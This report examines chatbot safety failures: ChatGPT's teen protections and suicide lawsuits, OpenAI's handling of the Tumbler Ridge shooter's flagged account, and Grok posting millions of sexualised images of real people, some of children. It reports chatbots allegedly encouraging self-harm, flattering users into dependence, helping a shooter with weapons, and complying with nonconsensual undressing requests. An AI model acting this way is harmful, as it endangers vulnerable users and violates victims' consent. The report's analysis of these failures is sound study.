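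OpenAI measured the effects of these changes itself. Common Sense Media's tests with Stanford, conducted after the October 2025 update, had less favourable results. The testers found that ChatGPT and its competitors had become much better at handling explicit messages about suicide, but that safeguards still weakened in longer conversations, including on teenagers' ChatGPT accounts. The tests covered 13 conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis, so they were much broader than OpenAI's test of long conversations about self-harm instructions.

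A year later, a larger test, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August 2026. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table shows how often the answers to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

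| Help included in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT did better on prompts about suicide and self-harm, where 88% of answers included some resource in both periods. However, the share with a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on these prompts, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. Simply making the model suggest help more often would not correct this pattern, because it already does so too often in some cases. A teenager who sees unnecessary referrals may also stop reading them.

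The teen version also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts included a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. In one conversation, after a tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. OpenAI was collecting ratings from a tester posing as a person in crisis, and this kind of feedback had helped make GPT-4o too agreeable.

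These results do not directly contradict OpenAI's scores. Common Sense Media's reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound and reported that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm in their tests. ChatGPT's main fault was that it failed to connect people with help, and some answers that do not name a resource may still be acceptable under OpenAI's guide. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause the decline. Common Sense Media did not measure how often its expert reviewers agreed.

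OpenAI also promised to alert parents when teenagers had dangerous conversations. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but received no alerts. OpenAI said afterwards that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could work. Some of the test accounts were newer than that, but others had been linked for long enough. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also blamed a possible technical delay. In longer tests on other accounts, the testers received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of the disclosure.

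Tom Seigel, who heads the institute at Common Sense Media that ran the test, said the product fell short even of OpenAI's own claims, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no control over the findings.

The protections also depend on OpenAI knowing a user's age. Testers posing as younger teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

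### The Raine case and OpenAI's defence

Adam Raine began discussing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT in December 2024, according to his parents. They allege that it encouraged him and helped with his preparations, and that it often failed to offer crisis resources. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The chatbot's mentions could include offers of help as well as harmful replies, so their number alone does not show that it encouraged him. The flags matter more because, if the count is right, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected a problem and the failure lay in what the company did with that information.

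In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that it was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to the filing, the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). Both sides' accounts of the replies could be true, because a chatbot that recommends help 100 times can still give dangerous answers at other moments. OpenAI's own description of its safeguards weakening implies this.

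The company also argued that Adam had misused the product, citing terms that prohibit use by teenagers without a parent's consent, use for self-harm and attempts to get around safeguards (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). But a person in crisis is unlikely to follow terms of use, so safeguards against self-harm have to work even for people who break those terms. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them.

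In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and in December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. A full transcript would show how ChatGPT's replies changed over time, unlike a selection of harmful messages or a count of referrals.

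### The coordinated California cases

The Raine lawsuit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, but others soon followed. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated 12 California cases, including Raine's (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs include people who say they survived serious psychological harm and families of people who died. Those who first asked for coordination argue that features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant encouragement to keep talking combined to foster dependence on the chatbot.

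Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, but it does not mean that the court accepts the allegations. By summer 2026 the proceeding included 19 lawsuits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

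Many of the cases concern GPT-4o, but a lawsuit filed in October 2026 concerns more recent conversations between ChatGPT and Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems and began discussing Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT that January. They allege that over three months the chatbot led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he asked directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that OpenAI did not alert them.

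These conversations took place after the October 2025 improvements but before OpenAI announced safety summaries. If the family's account is accurate, better answers to explicit questions did not prevent a risk that developed over months of apparently intellectual discussion. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, expects the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

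### Evidence about causation

OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers have missed harmful content. It denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The experiments with simulated users show that a model's answers can get worse under sustained pressure, but they cannot measure how those answers affect a person.

Causation is particularly hard to establish for an individual. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that someone would have died even without the chatbot, but the chatbot may still have contributed. A harmful reply may also affect a vulnerable person more than it would affect someone else. A court can examine the timing of messages and events, what the person wrote about the chatbot and the testimony of people who knew them, but it still has to judge what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

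The number of lawsuits cannot show how ChatGPT affects suicide risk among users in general. More than a million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT, and some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Others may have received help because of its referrals, and they would not appear in a lawsuit. Better evidence would come from comparing similar users who had different safeguards, for example because OpenAI introduced a change in one country before another. Researchers would also need to know what happened to those users, which raises the same privacy problem as the safety summaries.

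### The state lawsuits

States can partly avoid this problem by suing over what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also object to its collection of children's data. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

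A claim of deception depends mainly on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, so a state may not need to prove why a particular person died. The independent tests are especially relevant to such a claim because they compare a safeguard's performance with OpenAI's description of it. Oregon used Common Sense Media's results in its lawsuit of 17 November, alleging that ChatGPT for Teens had offered no resource in 25% of the cases that needed one.

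Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Oregon is suing OpenAI for negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance as well as deception, and that it claims losses of at least $2.035 billion. To recover damages for negligence, the state would have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused those losses. It also wants the court to require effective age checks and parental controls that work as advertised. OpenAI replied that it would keep working with experts and developing safeguards, and that it supports rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

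### Character.AI

Character.AI faces the same difficulty. It offers chatbots that simulate personal relationships, so long emotional conversations are an intended use. Tests of short exchanges represent its normal use even less well than they represent ChatGPT's.

In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged her son to kill himself. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI settled the case in January 2026, along with Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, so no trial decided what had caused the death.

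Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month and released the full complaint in October. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports allegations that the company's chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves in 2025, and that some users were children. The circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear. Google says it played no role in developing the products, and Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety.

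## Threats of violence, automatic flags and human review

OpenAI's software reportedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages, but a flag helps only if the company acts on it. When a user may hurt other people, the company also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It closed the account but did not contact the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

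### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automatic system flagged her account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shootings.

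The Wall Street Journal is the main source for what happened inside the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the newspaper's report, about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the case had not met OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account that month.

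Van Rootselaar also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history and several other sources, reports that she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026, and also discussed explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings. In some of the quoted replies, ChatGPT treated her as an ordinary hobbyist. If the magazine's report is accurate, the ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT to prepare, and it may have made her harder to monitor because a new account did not carry the old one's record.

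On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. At least 25 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack, but the public found out about the earlier ban only when The Wall Street Journal reported it 11 days later.

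Lawsuits give a different explanation for why OpenAI did not alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that employees recommended doing so and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) counts 37 lawsuits in California over the attack. OpenAI does not dispute that it reviewed the account and chose not to report it. The parties disagree about who made that choice and why, and whether a report would have prevented the shootings.

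### OpenAI's revised threshold

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February 2026. According to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), AI minister Evan Solomon said the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures". O'Leary's letter followed two days later and offered sympathy but no apology. OpenAI apologised separately. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automatic systems should be.

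The main change allows OpenAI's reviewers to refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today".

She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun revising its criteria before the shootings. Decisions made under the old criteria would stand unless somebody reopened them, and her letter did not mention any review of earlier cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked chief executive Sam Altman to reassess every message OpenAI had flagged in the previous year for possible referral to the RCMP. That would have been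 a large task, but it could have uncovered other cases in which reviewers had applied the old threshold.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to look for suspicious content and behaviour. Trained staff read a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess the small number of serious cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI imposes most bans for violence without involving anyone outside the company, and users can appeal against them.

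The word "imminent" is still a problem in this specification. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her, so even a reviewer who correctly predicted the shootings might have concluded that they were not imminent. OpenAI now says it would report the same account, which suggests that it interprets the word more loosely than before. A looser interpretation can cover more of the dangerous cases, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether two reviewers would reach the same decision.

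### Why most flags would be false

Real threats are rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless people. Two quantities describe its performance. Recall is the share of real threats that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. If a fraction p of users pose a real threat, the detector's recall is r, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, then

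precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and that 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, poses a real threat. A detector that catches 90% of these people flags 10,800 and misses 1,200. If it also flags 0.1% of all other users, it produces about 1.2 million false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the users it flags pose a real threat.

The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate falls and recall stays the same. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works 40 hours a week.

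| False-alarm rate | Real threats flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,800 | 1,200,000 | 0.9% | 2,520 |
| 0.01% | 10,800 | 120,000 | 8.3% | 270 |
| 0.001% | 10,800 | 12,000 | 47% | 48 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce the review work by almost nine-tenths, but 11 of every 12 flags would still be false. Raising the detector's threshold to achieve this would also lower recall. If recall fell to 60%, the detector would miss 4,800 dangerous people a week instead of 1,200.

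These inputs are assumed rather than measured from ChatGPT. The result depends heavily on how common real threats are, which depends on what counts as a real threat. Far fewer people carry out a shooting than express a wish to hurt someone. If only one user in a million posed a real threat, about one in 1,100 flags from the detector in the first row would be correct.

Human review improves precision but can still leave many wrongful reports. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of the real threats they see and mistakenly escalate only 1% of the false alarms. Starting from the first row of the table, they would report 9,720 real threats and 12,000 harmless people to the police, so more than half of the reports would be wrong. Starting from the second row, they would report the same number of real threats but only 1,200 harmless people, so 89% of the reports would be right. Better automatic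 detection therefore protects users from wrongful reports as well as saving reviewers' time.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the company can check a sample of its flags. Recall is much harder, because the missed threats are in conversations that nobody read. If there is one real threat per 100,000 users, reviewers would have to read the conversations of ten million randomly chosen users to find about 100 threats, then check how many the detector had flagged. That would be an enormous intrusion on privacy. A company can instead test its detector on invented threats or on known cases such as Tumbler Ridge, but these may not be typical of the threats it misses.

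OpenAI's April statement does not give the number of flags, the size of the review team or the time a flag waits for a reviewer. Separately, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts and rate ChatGPT's answers so that the answers can be improved. These contractors do not look for dangerous users and do not see usernames, so they are no substitute for a team that does.

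The time a message waits for human review matters because some warnings come very late. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses the chats of Phoenix Ikner, who faces murder charges over an attack at Florida State University in April 2025 and has pleaded not guilty. In the nearly three hours before the attack, he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings. Reviewing those messages the next day would have been too late. He had also sent more than 6,600 messages over the previous year, and dozens of conversations showed loneliness, suicidal thoughts or an interest in extremist violence. These earlier signs left more time to act but were much weaker grounds for calling the police.

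### When to tell the police

The case for reporting more users is that a chatbot company may know something that nobody else does. In June 2025 OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's violent scenarios. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and joined online discussions about gun videos, according to The Decoder. Each company could see only its own part of this activity, but the police could have combined the parts and compared them with what people in the town knew. A report in June would have given them about eight months. Nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to act, or whether acting would have stopped her.

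However, people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they do not intend to act on. If they expect the company to report such thoughts to the police, some will stop discussing them, and the chatbot will be unable to calm them or suggest help. This could affect many people, since far more users express suicidal intent each week than could plausibly be planning an attack. Routine reporting would also give the police access to private thoughts without a judge's approval.

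OpenAI's use of contractors complicates the argument from privacy. Cox reports that some of the prompts contractors read contain sensitive personal details, which OpenAI tries to remove but admits can get through. Conversations are therefore less private than many users probably believe. But a referral to the police has to identify someone to be useful, so it can bring an officer to the user's home in a way that a contractor reading a conversation without a username cannot.

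A mistaken report to the police can do serious harm. The person reported might be a novelist, a student of history or someone who was angry for an evening. An unexpected police visit can frighten a person in a mental health crisis and can turn violent, particularly if officers expect an armed attacker. OpenAI's appeals process can restore a banned account, but it cannot undo the visit, and a record of the visit may affect the person's later dealings with the authorities.

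Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides differ. Let b be the expected benefit of reporting a real threat and c the harm of reporting a harmless person. Reporting does more good than harm when the probability that the threat is real exceeds

c / (b + c).

The same reasoning sets the penalty for wrong answers in a test. If the benefit of reporting a real threat is 20 times the harm of reporting a harmless person, the company should report anyone with more than about a 5% chance of being a real threat. But the benefit depends on how often a report changes anything. If the 20-fold figure assumes that the police always prevent the violence, and they succeed only one time in ten, the benefit is only twice the harm and the threshold rises to 33%. People who trust the police to intervene well will therefore favour a much lower threshold than people who expect them to do little or make matters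 worse, even if both groups agree on how much lives and privacy matter.

Companies have options between silence and a police report. OpenAI alerts parents of teenagers, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. Such contacts may know whether a threat is serious and are less likely than police to escalate the situation. But they would not have been a safe choice in every case, because Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her own family.

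### The law in Canada and the United States

US privacy law generally forbids technology companies from disclosing users' private conversations, as The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) explains. The relevant federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, makes an exception for emergencies. It allows, but does not require, a provider to give the authorities a user's messages if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury makes immediate disclosure necessary.

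In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The patient in that case had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. Fortune (2026) reports that most states now recognise some version of this duty and considers whether the same reasoning applies to AI companies. The argument in favour is that users confide similar things to the companies' models, and most of the companies have systems that detect warning signs.

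But a therapist knows the patient, can ask further questions and deals with only a few threats, while a chatbot company has to find threats among hundreds of millions of strangers. California also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A similar limit for chatbots would probably exclude many general fantasies about violence, and might have excluded Van Rootselaar's scenarios in June 2025.

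In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took a different approach by opening a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. OpenAI denied the allegations. The investigation concerns the chatbot's answers as well as the company's failure to warn anyone, so it could lead to a finding against OpenAI without settling when a company must report a user.

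When the Tumbler Ridge shootings happened, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also allowed disclosure without consent in an emergency, but did not require it. Two weeks after the attack, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to include chatbots in a new version of an online harms bill that had lapsed in 2025. According to The Logic, the federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms. In September, after Mother Jones published some of the shooter's conversations, the government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

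Any new duty to report would change the threshold companies choose. If a company could be liable for a missed threat but never for a wrongful report, it would have a reason to report almost every doubtful case, and the police would receive far more false alarms than they could investigate. Legislators could reduce this risk by defining the duty narrowly and requiring companies to publish how many users they report and how many of those reports the police consider justified. In the letter, O'Leary promised more transparency about referrals but did not commit OpenAI to publishing those figures.

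## Grok's image editing and sexualised pictures of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress strangers, and it published millions of sexualised pictures, some of them of children. xAI's acceptable use policy banned sexualised depictions of children and pornographic depictions of real people. That rule was much clearer than OpenAI's threshold for reporting messages to the police, which staff disagreed about when they reviewed Van Rootselaar's messages.

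### How the requests spread

Grok's tools for making and editing images became available to all X users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). On 29 December, Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click (Red Hot Cyber, *The Grok scandal*, 2026). Users could also reply to someone's photo and tell Grok's public account what to change. Grok then posted the altered picture on X without asking the person in it.

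Interest in Grok's image editing rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children in pictures.

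xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said that child sexual abuse material was illegal and prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*. A longer apology also circulated, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok had generated it at a user's request. It was therefore no evidence of what the company knew or was doing. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

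The specification had some weaknesses. A picture of an adult in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, and X did not explicitly prohibit edits producing such pictures until mid-January. According to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia also alleges that Grok's published system prompt instructed it to "assume good intent" and not to treat certain words that often refer to minors as proof of age. But Grok also produced sexualised pictures of children, which were unacceptable under xAI's policy despite both weaknesses.

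### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, published its figures in its report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026).

| Source | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
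|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None given |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |

All three used AI models to classify the images. AI Forensics used a small Google model and checked 100 images by hand. The New York Times used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It applied the share of sexual images to the 4.4 million images posted over nine days. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on a random sample and scaled the result up to about 4.6 million images over 11 days.

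The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The newspaper counted only women and described its estimate as conservative. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH included men and children, and counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. A classifier looking for sexual content might not flag some of those pictures. AI Forensics covered eight days, six of them before the surge that began on 31 December. The researcher Genevieve Oh found an even higher share, 85%, in early January, TechSpot reports.

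Chance in the sampling adds little uncertainty to CCDH's total. It found 12,995 sexualised images among 20,000, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The classifier matters more. Red Hot Cyber reports that it had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged multiplied by the classifier's precision and divided by its recall. If all the classifier's errors were false alarms, its precision would be about 0.905 and its recall would be 1, so the true total would be 2.7 million. If all its errors were sexualised images it failed to flag, the true total would be 3.3 million. The estimate could therefore be off by about 10% even if the classifier did as well on these images as it had in testing.

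Estimates for children are less certain because they rest on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,338 on X, or about 231 for each image found. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Researchers checked the 101 images by hand, which removed false alarms but could not find images the classifier had missed. In the AI Forensics sample, 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, which was 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's 101 images were 0.5% of its sample.

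None of these counts shows how many people Grok undressed without their consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total may include invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, estimated nonconsensual images in December at roughly one a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. CCDH's figure works out to 190 a minute, but it covers a broader category and includes the surge that followed Musk's post.

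### The limits X and xAI imposed

X first restricted Grok's image tools on 8 January, limiting them to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. Subscribers could still make the same pictures, and Virginia argues that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), it also blocked all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports the next day that the first block was not yet working. A week later, Grok's account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.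 Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot itself after the announcement, using photos of themselves and each other. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented, and sometimes that they were vulnerable or would be humiliated. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. xAI did not answer detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

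The reporters did not request full nudity, so their test did not cover Grok's limits on more explicit images. A model often cannot tell whether someone in a photo has agreed to an edit, but the reporters told Grok that the people in the photos had not. A lack of that information therefore does not excuse Grok's responses.

Later checks still found failures, though they cannot show how common these were. NBC News found dozens of sexualised AI images of real women posted on X in one month, well after the January pledge. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos made with Grok and found that dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent. Social Media Today reports that users had shared some of these links on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI removed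 the links WIRED had found.

### Where a safeguard can act

A company can limit an image tool at several points. In training, it can leave sexual images out of the data and teach the model to refuse certain edits. A request filter can check the user's instructions and uploaded photo before the model generates anything, and an output filter can check the finished picture. The company can also design the product to restrict whose photos users can edit and who sees the results, and it can suspend people who break its policy.

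If safeguards fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Suppose the model's training stops 80% of harmful requests, a request filter catches 80% of the rest and an output filter catches 95% of what remains. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2% get through, or 6,000 out of three million. The output filter alone would let through 150,000. Real safeguards sometimes miss the same requests, since an innocently worded request may get past both the model's training and the request filter. An output filter is valuable partly because it examines the picture rather than the wording.

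Grok's output filter was either missing or very weak in January. CCDH and AI Forensics found the images with small commercial models, and xAI could have run a similar check on each picture before Grok posted it. The check would also have blocked some legitimate pictures, such as swimwear advertisements, but xAI could have applied it only to edits of real people. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) reports that the company said in November 2026 that it automatically screens every prompt and every finished image. If both filters were running in January, they failed on a huge scale, and if xAI added them later, it launched the feature without two of the most direct safeguards.

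There is less evidence about training. Lawsuits accuse xAI of training on child sexual abuse material and of omitting standard protections, but no court has ruled on these claims. Reuters' comparison shows that competitors' products could refuse the requests, but not whether the refusals came from the models or from the filters around them. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 unsuccessful attempts. In others it returned a generic error, gave no answer or drew a different person.

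The product's design made the problem worse. Anyone could edit a stranger's photo, at first for free, and xAI had marketed a "spicy mode" for sexual content. The company also had few people to anticipate the consequences. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

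Account rules could not make up for these gaps, because they take effect only after someone has made a picture. The 20,000 images that AI Forensics collected came from 8,500 users, fewer than three each on average, so banning a small group of heavy users would not have removed most of the images. In July 2026 xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). A lawsuit may deter others, but it is a slow way to enforce a rule against thousands of people.

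### How publication on X changed the harm

Earlier "nudifying" apps gave the picture to the person who requested it, who then had to find somewhere to share it. Grok published it immediately, often in the replies to the victim's own post. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of cases, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all kinds of requests, but they show how easily a stranger could involve Grok in someone's conversation. Some teenagers had posted photos of themselves with harmless requests, and other users replied asking for sexualised versions.

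A public reply can reach the victim's friends, colleagues and followers, and it shows everyone who sees it how to make another. Most of the victims were probably not famous, since only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a recognisable public figure. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. At CCDH's average rate, Grok posted that many sexualised images in under four hours. The comparison is rough, because a still picture of someone in swimwear is usually less harmful than a pornographic video.

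Publishing the images also made them harder to remove. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

Outsiders could count the images on X because they were public, but they cannot measure what users make privately in Grok's app. The fall in images on X after January therefore does not show how far total production fell. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's study of such images on the platform.

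### Safety as a property of the whole product

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. Its text may be identical to that of an ordinary business message, and the model has no information about where the link leads. A model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would be useless for much office work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where more context is available and an email provider, for instance, can scan the link.

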